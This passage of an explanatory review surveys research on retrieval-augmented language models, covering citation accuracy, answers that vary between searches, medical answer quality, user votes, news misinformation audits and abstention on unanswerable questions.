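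Seo and colleagues counted a citation as a failure when the claim was missing from the cited page or came from an unrelated part of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.3% of its citations and GPT-5 mini in 44.9%. The researchers could retrieve pages for only 63.2% of all citations. They used a language model to grade the citations, and its grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 200.

Long research reports have the same problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write such reports. The leading models' links nearly always worked, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may be too harsh on long passages with one link,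 because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

### Answers that change from one search to the next

If one search finds an old page listing a fee of 80 and the next finds a new page listing 95, a model that follows its documents will answer 80 and then 95. Just rewording the question can cause this. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures how much of the inconsistency comes from the search. The researchers reworded questions from six test sets, answered them with Llama 3.1 8B, and had a model judge whether the answers agreed. They then repeated the test but gave the model the same documents for every wording of a question.

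| Test set | Overlap between the documents found | Agreement with a new search for each wording | Agreement with fixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step) | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step) | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Keeping the retrieved documents the same removed about half of the disagreement on TriviaQA and a quarter on HotpotQA, and the other datasets fell in between. The remaining disagreement came from the model, which answered differently when the wording changed, even with the same evidence.

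Deployed systems also give different answers when asked the same question again. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) repeated questions that called for yes, no or neither. The answer changed in up to 27% of cases within five minutes and up to 28% within a day. Since the longer wait added so little, new information on the web can't explain most of the changes.

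The sources also vary a lot between runs of the same question. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that the overlap between the websites cited in two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google's AI Overviews kept more of their wording after a tiny edit to the question when their sources stayed similar (a correlation of 0.62).

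But different sources may not be the main reason for different answers. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 200 questions that called for a list. Two answers from the same system to the same question listed different items first 32% of the time. Answers that shared more sources were only slightly more alike, and ChatGPT answers differed even when they had the same search query and cited websites.

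That seems to conflict with the results for reworded questions, but the two studies used different methods. The Llama researchers knew which documents the model received and turned off random word choice. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues saw only the sources that the companies display, and many of their questions called for lists with no single right order. The documents probably matter more for a question with one correct answer, such as the passport fee, than they did for those lists.

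## Requests for information, from single facts to long explanations

When someone asks for a long explanation, such as why passports have chips, the model can usually supply some of the facts without retrieval. Retrieval can add facts and sources, but it can also narrow the answer if the model writes only about what the retrieved passages cover.

### How retrieval can narrow a long answer

Suppose a good explanation of the chips needs six facts, and the model gives four of them without documents. The search returns passages that are mostly about forgery but contain three of the six facts, including one the model left out. If the model combines the passages with what it learned in training, it can give five facts. If it uses only the passages, it can give at most three, fewer than it gave without documents, though each now has a source.

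In general, let $L$ be the needed facts in the closed-book answer, $P$ the needed facts in the passages, and $n$ the number of facts needed. The most complete answer possible in each case is then

$$\text{using both: } \frac{|L \cup P|}{n} \qquad \text{using only the passages: } \frac{|P|}{n}$$

Telling a model to use only the retrieved documents does little harm when its training didn't cover the subject, as with a private contract, but it can make the answer much worse when the model could have written a decent explanation without them.

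Search systems tend to make $P$ small. *Search for Coverage* (2026) notes that the questions used to train them typically need only one or a few facts. According to *LANCER* (2026), most first-stage retrieval methods favor relevant documents with common facts, so five passages about passport chips may all make the same point about forgery. The model may also leave out facts that the passages contain. To address this, the system in *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) keeps the same passages, asks the model which evidence it has underused, and has it write the answer again.

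Studies that count the facts in the same model's long answers with and without retrieval are hard to find, so the closest evidence is experts' ratings of how complete the answers were.

### Two health studies with opposite results

In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 100 questions from a public forum where patients consult eye doctors. With retrieval, the model received the ten closest matches from a store of about 70,000 documents. Ten medical students and doctors rated the answers to 30 of the questions without knowing which answers had used retrieval. Retrieval improved the answers' sources but lowered their average ratings for accuracy and completeness.

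In *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries*, Moureau, Davis and Hong (2025) found improvements in everything they measured. They gave GPT-4 a professional society's patient leaflets on pelvic floor disorders and asked it ten common questions. Six specialists rated the answers, and the median total score rose from 16 to 22 out of 30.

| | Eye care | Urogynecology |
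|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Documents | 66,269 journal abstracts, 1,494 wiki articles and 24 practice guidelines | Patient leaflets from one society |
| Questions rated | 30, from a public forum | 10, on topics taken from the leaflets |
| Raters | 6 medical students, 3 residents, 1 specialist | 6 specialists |
| Scoring | Averages of three separate ratings from 1 to 5 | Medians of six ratings from 1 to 5, and of their sum |
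| Accuracy | 3.52 → 3.23 | 3 → 4 |
| Completeness | 3.47 → 3.27 | 3 → 4 |
| Sources | 1.86 → 2.48 | 2 → 5 |

The scoring explains some of the contrast. The urogynecology total includes a rating for sources, which rose more than any other rating. The specialists had to see the links to rate the sources, so by then they knew which version had used retrieval. Without the source rating, the median total rose less but still substantially, from 14.5 to 18 out of 25. The specialists also preferred the answer with retrieval in 81% of blinded comparisons.

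The eye-care losses may be smaller than they look. The drop in completeness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The drop in accuracy is based on a reported overall average of 3.23 with retrieval, which is lower than the average for any of the three topics (3.41 for cataract, 3.39 for glaucoma and 3.35 for retina). Since each topic had ten questions, the overall average should be about 3.38, which would halve the drop.

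Even so, the eye-care answers did not improve the way the urogynecology answers did, most likely because their documents matched the questions less well. Moureau and colleagues took their question topics from the leaflets, so the search could nearly always find a leaflet on the subject. A leaflet is also a fairly complete answer written for patients, whereas a journal abstract usually reports the result of one study. An abstract can closely match a patient's question about cataract surgery and still contain little of what the patient needs to know. Gilson and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to irrelevant documents.

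The models differed too, and GPT-3.5 was probably worse than GPT-4 at ignoring passages that didn't help. Differences between the raters are a less convincing explanation, because the same people rated both versions in each study, so a strict rater would have lowered both scores. But Moureau and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists may have favored answers that reflected their profession's consensus, which the leaflets express. Their retrieval version also had special instructions, including a ban on citing anything except the leaflets, so retrieval wasn't the only difference. Finding out how much each factor matters would require changing one at a time, for instance by giving the same model leaflets in one run and abstracts in another.

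The eye-care results by topic resemble the pattern for short facts, where retrieval helps least when the model already does well. Accuracy on cataract questions was the highest without retrieval, at 3.91, and fell by half a point with it. Accuracy on retina questions was the lowest without retrieval, at 3.21, and rose by 0.14, though that gain could be due to chance. Some of this pattern may also be luck, since a topic that scored unusually high by chance in one condition would tend to score lower in the other.

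Retrieval improved the references in the eye-care answers but did not make the answers more accurate. Across all 100 questions, the share of references that were real and correctly described rose from 20.6% to 54.5%, while the share that GPT-3.5 invented fell from 45.3% to 18.8%. Only 173 of the 277 references in the answers with retrieval came from the ten documents that the search supplied. In one example, two of the three references were irrelevant to the question. A patient checking such an answer would find a real paper more often, but the paper would not necessarily support the advice.

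### Vague questions

Patients often describe a problem without the details a doctor needs. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025) used past conversations between Chinese patients and doctors as the documents for retrieval. Each patient's question has a short title that states the main point, such as "What are the symptoms of gastric cancer?", and a longer description that may go off topic. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 250 cases, with and without the title.

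When the model and the search had both the title and the description, retrieval raised the average rating from 4.53 to 4.66 out of 5. With the description alone, retrieval raised the rating from 4.54 to 4.62, a little over half as much. The answers without retrieval already scored so high that neither gain could have been large. In an earlier round with GPT-3.5 and only cancer questions, three medical experts rated the answers 4.04 without retrieval and 4.75 with it.

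The ratings are weak evidence that vague questions benefit less from retrieval. Muhetaer and colleagues describe the raters in the GPT-4o test as both "simulated physician raters" and experienced specialists, so it is unclear who or what gave the scores. The result also depended on the search method. When the search merged keyword and vector rankings and then reranked them, the answers scored 4.83 with the description alone and 4.71 with the title added. With this search, retrieval improved on the closed-book answers more when the title was missing.

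The individual failures are more informative. Muhetaer and colleagues examined the 5% of answers whose wording overlapped least with the real doctor's reply:

- One patient asked what could cause a dull pain in the abdomen that came and went. The doctor had distinguished digestive, urinary and gynecological causes and listed warning signs. The search mostly found general text about diet, stress and lifestyle, and the model suggested ways to feel more comfortable without mentioning the possible causes or when to get help.
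- Another asked whether a stone in the lower part of the kidney was serious. According to the doctor, this depended on its size, since stones under 0.4 cm can pass without treatment and those over 0.6 cm need a procedure. The search found an advertisement for a patented shockwave machine. The answer mixed its claims with medical advice and left out the sizes.
- A question about how to treat orchitis, an inflammation of the testicle, brought up documents on both the acute and the chronic form. The model combined antibiotics for one with long-term rehabilitation for the other.

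A patient's vague question about pain matches many passages about equally well, and it lacks the details needed to pick out the ones that fit that patient. A doctor would ask how long the pain had lasted, but a system that searches immediately has to base its answer on an average patient or on whichever patient the passages describe.

Adding the missing details can help. Hwang and Lee (2026) gave dialysis patients in South Korea one of two chatbots that retrieved from the same documents, but only one chatbot also used the patient's clinical data. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot rated their remaining need for information about medication and diet at 2.93 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for patients with the other chatbot. Each group had only 14 patients, and the personalized chatbot was not significantly better than ordinary care. Because both chatbots used retrieval,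 the trial tested the value of adding the patient's details but not the value of the documents.

### What users prefer

Outside medicine, the largest body of evidence on how people judge long answers comes from votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and choose the one they prefer. In seven weeks they collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like explanations, recommendations, analysis or a summary of several sources.

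To test what search adds, the researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro against itself on a general chat site, with search turned on for one version and off for the other. They hid the citations so that links would not sway the voters. Out of 544 comparisons, 143 votes went to the version with search, 156 went to the version without it, and 245 were ties. Overall, then, search made no clear difference, but the result varied with the purpose of the question:

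| Purpose | Result on the general chat site |
|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Voters preferred search (p = 0.012) |
| Combining information from several sources | Voters leaned toward search (p = 0.095) |
| Analysis, guidance and creative writing | Many ties, with no significant difference |
| Working on a text, such as summarizing or rewriting it | Voters leaned toward no search (p = 0.077) |

With this many categories, a p-value of 0.012 could still be due to chance, but a second test supports the result for facts. The researchers compared Gemini without search to a range of models with search on the search site, where people tend to ask questions that need current information. The models with search won 126 votes and Gemini won 90, with 99 ties, and the difference was clearest for factual questions. This comparison is less fair because the models differed in more than search. The differences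 in the other categories could be due to chance. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the version without search may have done better on text work because it used more lists and headings.

People's votes are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Miroyan and colleagues treat votes as personal preferences. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Users favored longer answers, although this effect was less than half as strong when they wanted a fact. They also favored answers with more citations.

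It hardly mattered to voters whether those citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning votes. The estimate was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant links may have won for other reasons. But users who don't open the links can't tell whether they support the text, and Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

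A company that judges retrieval by user votes could therefore overestimate how much it improves answers, because retrieval adds links and users seem to prefer answers with links even when the facts are no better. The general chat site hid citations, which removed this advantage and may partly explain why the overall result there was so close.

### News and contested claims

Questions about the news usually need retrieval, but the web contains false reports of recent events, some of them spread by governments. A model with search may find a false report before it finds a correction.

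Several organizations regularly test how chatbots handle such questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online and counts how often the chatbots repeat them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. In NewsGuard's January edition, it was more than 28%. The latest audit, the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for May, covered 11 chatbots and 10 claims, but the public announcement gives no failure rate.

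Web search may explain little of that increase, although many chatbots gained it between the two audits. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also made chatbots more willing to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's figures, which show that chatbots declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. In 2024 they got 18% of all questions wrong, or 26% of those they answered. Among answered questions, the failure rate therefore rose from 26% to 35%, about half the reported increase. Even this smaller rise may have little to do with search, because the claims changed and the chatbots may have declined the hardest questions in 2024.

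*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, covers sourcing as well as accuracy. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to the EBU press release. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were false. Gemini had the highest rate of significant problems, 76%, largely because of poor sourcing. The study was still cited alongside the EBU's call for new rules in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

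Neither organization's audits isolate the effect of search, because they don't compare the same chatbot with search on and off. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also lacks this comparison, but it compares chatbots with ordinary search engines. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story less often than search engines did. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story.

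The short AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both the chatbots and the links below the summaries. Google's summaries rejected most of the false stories, while Bing's failed to reject most of them. All of these systems draw on the web, so the difference comes from which pages a system finds and what the model does with them. Sites aligned with the governments in question appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

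*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of search. The researchers asked models to rate 6,137 political claims on the six-step scale of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the ratings with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each step equal weight. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary version, and the search version of GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with search, but it almost never cited a page, so it may have made little use of what it found.

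These gains are large partly because the verdicts were easy to find online. GPT-4o with search cited the PolitiFact article containing the verdict it had to predict in 46% of its answers. The researchers also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with the verdict, which raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.16 even when it already had web search. The models could evidently follow a reliable fact-check once they had it, but web search often failed to supply it.

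DeVerna and colleagues did not test claims too new to have been fact-checked. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about fake images and false stories and got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on them.

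## Questions that have no good answer

NPR's question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery has no direct answer, because Ukraine did not bomb it. A good response corrects the mistake instead of giving a reason. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of question like this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, and the examples below are theirs.

| Kind | Example | A good response |
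|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Explain that it hasn't taken place yet |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Point out that tigers don't lay eggs |
| Underspecified question | What is the capital of Georgia? | Ask whether the user means the country or the US state, or give both Tbilisi and Atlanta |

All three responses count as abstention because none gives a single definite answer to the question as asked. A better search might find the missing answer when the context is insufficient, but not when the question has no good answer. It may still find a passage that shows what is wrong with the question.

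### How a search can undo an abstention

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed from a copy of Wikipedia the pages that answered each of 557 questions, then let models search the rest. In 65% of their wrong answers, the models copied words from an irrelevant passage. Those questions had answers elsewhere, but a search returns related passages just as readily when no answer exists.

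Xie and colleagues describe a case in which the model Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without search, it replied that there were none, because nobody has shown that Atlantis existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. Many people have proposed sites for Atlantis, so a search easily finds a candidate.

Another question was "Who was playing when the shooting started?" Without search, a small Llama model's reply was a request to clarify which shooting the user meant. With search, its reply named a band that was on stage when a shooting began at an Ohio nightclub in 2004. The retrieved facts may well have been accurate, but nothing in the question indicated that the user meant that shooting.

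### The over-searching study

Xie and colleagues took 594 questions with no good answer from existing test sets: 146 with unknown answers, 192 with false premises and 256 that were underspecified. They paired these with 594 answerable questions of similar topic and length. Nine models answered all the questions with and without search. When search was on, the models could choose to search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. The table gives percentages.

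| Model | Right answers, no search → search | Abstention, no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 → 71.7 | 53.5 → 47.6 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 → 73.2 | 52.3 → 49.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 → 72.5 | 50.0 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7 → 72.1 | 52.8 → 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2 → 72.8 | 53.3 → 51.2 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 → 54.2 | 60.8 → 27.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3 → 64.2 | 53.5 → 49.1 |
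| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 → 71.3 | 52.0 → 48.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1 → 67.5 | 54.1 → 53.2 |
| Average | 55.5 → 68.8 | 53.6 → 47.7 |

Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.3 points and lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones by 5.9 points. The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes. The 12.8% is also calculated from a printed average of 54.7%, which doesn't match the nine models' scores.

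Hermes3-3B accounts for almost two-thirds of the average drop in abstention. Without search, it abstained more than any other model and gave the fewest right answers, so it may have been declining many questions of every kind. Among the other eight models, average abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

The effect on those eight also depended on the kind of question. Abstention hardly changed when the answer was unknown (63.1% without search and 63.5% with it). With search, it fell from 67.8% to 64.1% on questions with false premises and from 27.1% to 23.2% on underspecified questions. Even without search, the models gave a definite answer to nearly three-quarters of the underspecified questions.

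Differences of a few points also depend on the grading. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with a human on 84 of 100 responses. Some labels are also debatable. When asked where the star of Bethlehem is located, one model mentioned the silver star in the Church of the Nativity. The study counts this as a failure, though many people would consider it a reasonable answer.

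### More searches, more reasoning and noisier text

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues gave o4-mini its own search tool and raised the limit from 0 to 19 searches. Accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and peaked at around seven. Abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. The average of the two scores rose from 57.4% without search to 60.9% with a limit of three, then slipped to 60.1% with a limit of 19.

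To compare results with their cost, the study divides the total cost by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions:

$$\text{tokens per correct response} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question, $g$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, $x$ the number it read and $s$ the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. In the main test, search doubled the average cost from 382 to 765 tokens. For o4-mini with its own search tool, the cost rose from 722 tokens with no search to 9,120 with a limit of 19 searches.

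Low token use is not always a good sign, however, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would be correct on half of this test while using almost no tokens. Rising token use doesn't prove that the searches were wasted either, since a right answer may be worth far more than the tokens it took. Better evidence of waste comes from the five models with published document counts, which fetched about twice as many documents for the unanswerable questions as for the same number of answerable ones.

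Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the tokens per correct response, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%, and abstention fell only from 46.6% to 45.4%. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

Noisier text had a similar effect. When six models searched general web text instead of Wikipedia, their cost was 3.6 times as high, while abstention stayed at about 50%. With live web search, accuracy was slightly higher than with Wikipedia (72.3% against 71.4%), but abstention was lower (46.5% against 50.2%). The open web probably contains more pages that appear to answer unanswerable questions.

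### Evidence that no answer exists, and other remedies

Xie and colleagues also had a model label each retrieved passage by whether it indicated that the question was flawed or had no answer. When all the passages for a question did so, the six models abstained 89–99% of the time, compared with 16–20% when none did. Such passages made up only 13–22% of those retrieved for the unanswerable questions.

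This comparison probably exaggerates how much the passages help. A search for a question about a mythical animal is likely to return a page that calls the animal mythical, which the model may already have known. A search for an underspecified question seldom returns a page explaining what is missing. As a more direct test, the researchers added ten artificial passages per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, though many of these passages may have ranked too low to reach the model.

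Changing the instructions worked better. These are averages for the six models with search on.

| Remedy | Right answers | Abstention | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warn that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Add a warning and worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| First judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
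| Add artificial passages to the collection | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The same six models abstained on 52.5% of the unanswerable questions without search or a warning. A short warning changed abstention by about 10 points, while search changed it by about 2. The study didn't test the warning without search, and the models might have abstained even more in that case. Even with the best remedy, they answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined to answer. The worked examples were close to the test questions (one asked who will be US president in 2050), which may have made that remedy look better than it would be in ordinary use.

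Chandradevan and colleagues changed the search tool so that it could report finding nothing reliable. For two Qwen3 models, this raised abstention from 23% to 97% when the answer was missing from the index, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 28% to 57%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory instead, and their abstention rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered 39% of the questions correctly without any supporting passage, so ignoring the tool's message often led to a correct answer, but it would not do so on a question that nobody can answer.

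In that test, the tool had advance information about which questions lacked evidence, but a real tool has to infer this. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the most sensitive detector refused at least once on about two-thirds of the questions whose answers were missing, but it also did so on about 30% of the answerable ones.

### Tests on 2026 models

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models newer than those in the over-searching study. Each of its 889 questions has one of the same three defects hidden in a chain of two to five steps. To succeed, a model had to abstain and identify the defect. With search, the success rate fell for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 28.5% to 25.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 39.6% to 26.8%. Only Qwen3.5-397B's rose, from 41.4% to 42.9%.

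One question was which team is the most valuable in the same league as the team Bo Jackson "currently plays for". Jackson retired in the 1990s, and Kimi-K2.5 pointed this out when it answered without search. After seven searches, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for them, and gave the name of a team as its answer.

But wrong answers became more common for only two of the ten models. Much of the fall came from models that used up their eight searches without giving a final response, which Qwen3.6-27B did on 54.8% of the questions. Xie, Sun and colleagues did not ask for an answer once the searches ran out, as a commercial product probably would. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes. The results are good evidence that models keep searching when they should stop, but weaker evidence that search leads them to make more false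 claims.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found that a single search can make models abstain (reply that they lack the answer) more often. They tested 27 models on questions about features of the game *Minecraft* that appeared on its wiki after the date of the documents provided. With reasoning on and off counted separately, there were 40 set-ups. In 38 of them, models abstained significantly more often with five retrieved passages than with none.

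For example, one question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8, but the correct answer was 4. With retrieval, it declined to answer. The retrieved passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which made it easier to detect that copper was missing.

Letting the models request up to two more rounds of search reduced abstention further in 30 of the 40 set-ups, but accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Most of the benefit for o4-mini also came early.

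### When retrieval corrects a false premise

Some models responded to the *Minecraft* question by denying its premise. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and therefore gave 0 points. The item is real but newer than the documents. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as errors because something missing from a set of documents may still exist. Denying the premise would be a good response if the item were invented.

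Retrieval is more useful when a passage directly contradicts the premise. Do and colleagues made about 200 false-premise questions by changing a detail, such as a surname or a date, in questions based on real facts. The prompt allowed models to reply that the premise was false. With retrieval, GPT-5 identified 50.5% of the false premises, up from 24%, and GPT-5 mini identified 35%, up from 8%. But the rate fell from 10% to 1.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 12.2% to 5% for Llama-3.3-70B.

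The difference probably arises because the best passage matches the question in everything except the altered detail. A model that checks the details can notice the mismatch, while a less careful one takes the answer from the passage. The two GPT-5 models reason before they answer, and the two models that did worse don't. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, scored lower with retrieval, but its score without retrieval was inflated because it also labelled many valid questions as having false premises.

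A system can also use retrieved facts to check a question's premise before the model answers, as in *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025). One version classified 91% of the questions correctly but caught only 38% of the false premises. Most of the questions it classified correctly had no false premise, so its overall accuracy doesn't reflect how many false premises it missed.

### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

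All ten models in *HopRefusalBench* did worst on underspecified questions, with success rates of 1.2–11.6%, compared with 17.1–59.0% on questions with false premises. Retrieval can find a page that contradicts a false premise, but not the detail that a user left out of a question.

People often leave out such details. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an agent's first answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the original, usually the question's scope (such as a period or place), a technical term or a preference about the answer.

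Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in existing research questions, for instance by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". They gave both versions to three research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The answers to the vaguer questions met significantly fewer of the original questions' requirements. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited pages supported the claims about as often as before, so checking citations would not reveal the problem.

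The agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training, which suggests that the models filled the gaps with their own assumptions. The agents often failed to detect that a question was incomplete, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking the user.

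## Decision support and numerical estimates

People who want help with a decision often give many details, and the right evidence depends on them. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, asked models how much contrast dye to give a three-year-old weighing 15 kg for a CT scan. Without documents, a small Llama model suggested 5–10 mL in total. With retrieved guidance, it suggested 22.5–30 mL, or 1.5–2.0 mL per kilogram. To answer correctly, a model must have the dosing rule and apply it to the child's weight.

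Omitting a warning can do as much harm as stating something false. In another case, the patient had an overactive thyroid, and the model, answering without documents, didn't mention that the dye can trigger a thyroid crisis. A doctor couldn't tell from such an answer alone that a warning was missing.

### An expert study of medical retrieval

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on questions like these in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, which they later revised to include models as new as GPT-5.4. They checked what the search found, what the model cited, and whether the final answer was good.

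The study used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, which typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Retrieval supplied 16 passages per question from medical abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia.

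The researchers broke the expert answers into 1,924 "must-have" facts, nearly ten per question. Doctors had already marked these facts for the patient questions, and GPT-4o selected them for the exam questions. GPT-4o agreed with a medical student on 80.9% of a sample. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers. Those who rated the answers did not know which had used retrieval.

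The search did badly, especially on the exam questions. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one must-have fact.

| Top 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have facts covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Kim and colleagues point out that finding the right evidence can take clinical reasoning, since an exam question may list a patient's symptoms without naming the disease.

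Of the relevant passages that the search found, GPT-4o cited 48.5% and Llama only 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. The cited passages covered 30.6% of the must-have facts for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama. The search did not supply 11.1% of GPT-4o's references or 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers checked a sample of these references and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of Llama's.

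Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of answers with no false statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o, a drop of 12 answers out of 200. For Llama it fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a drop of two answers, which could easily be chance. The answers also included a smaller share of the must-have facts, down 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 5.3 points for Llama. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual.

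### False statements and missing facts

In a medical example of the distracting effect, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study of how the body processes the drug, which had used a 400 mg dose but had not examined which dose was safest. Because the study was real and about ibuprofen, a reader who only glanced at the citation would probably accept it. In a cruder case, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

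Across all answers with retrieval, 94.0% of Llama's statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. The irrelevant passages may not explain all of this difference, since questions for which the search finds little relevant material may also be harder to answer.

Retrieval also made models leave out facts that they had included without it. The next table shows the percentage of must-have facts that the answers included without and with retrieval.

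| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

Each row compares the same facts with and without retrieval, so question difficulty can't explain the changes. The bottom row is the best evidence that retrieval causes omissions, because the search alone determines which facts belong there. Llama's coverage of those facts fell by about seven points, apparently because it kept to the passages. The other two rows are harder to interpret because a model is more likely to cite a passage for a fact it was going to mention anyway. Some of the gain in the top row and the loss in the middle row could therefore appear even if the passages had no effect.

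### Rewriting the search and filtering the results

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both problems with two existing methods. Their enhanced pipeline works as follows:

1. The model answers the question without documents, reasoning step by step.
2. The system uses that answer as the search query, in place of the original question.
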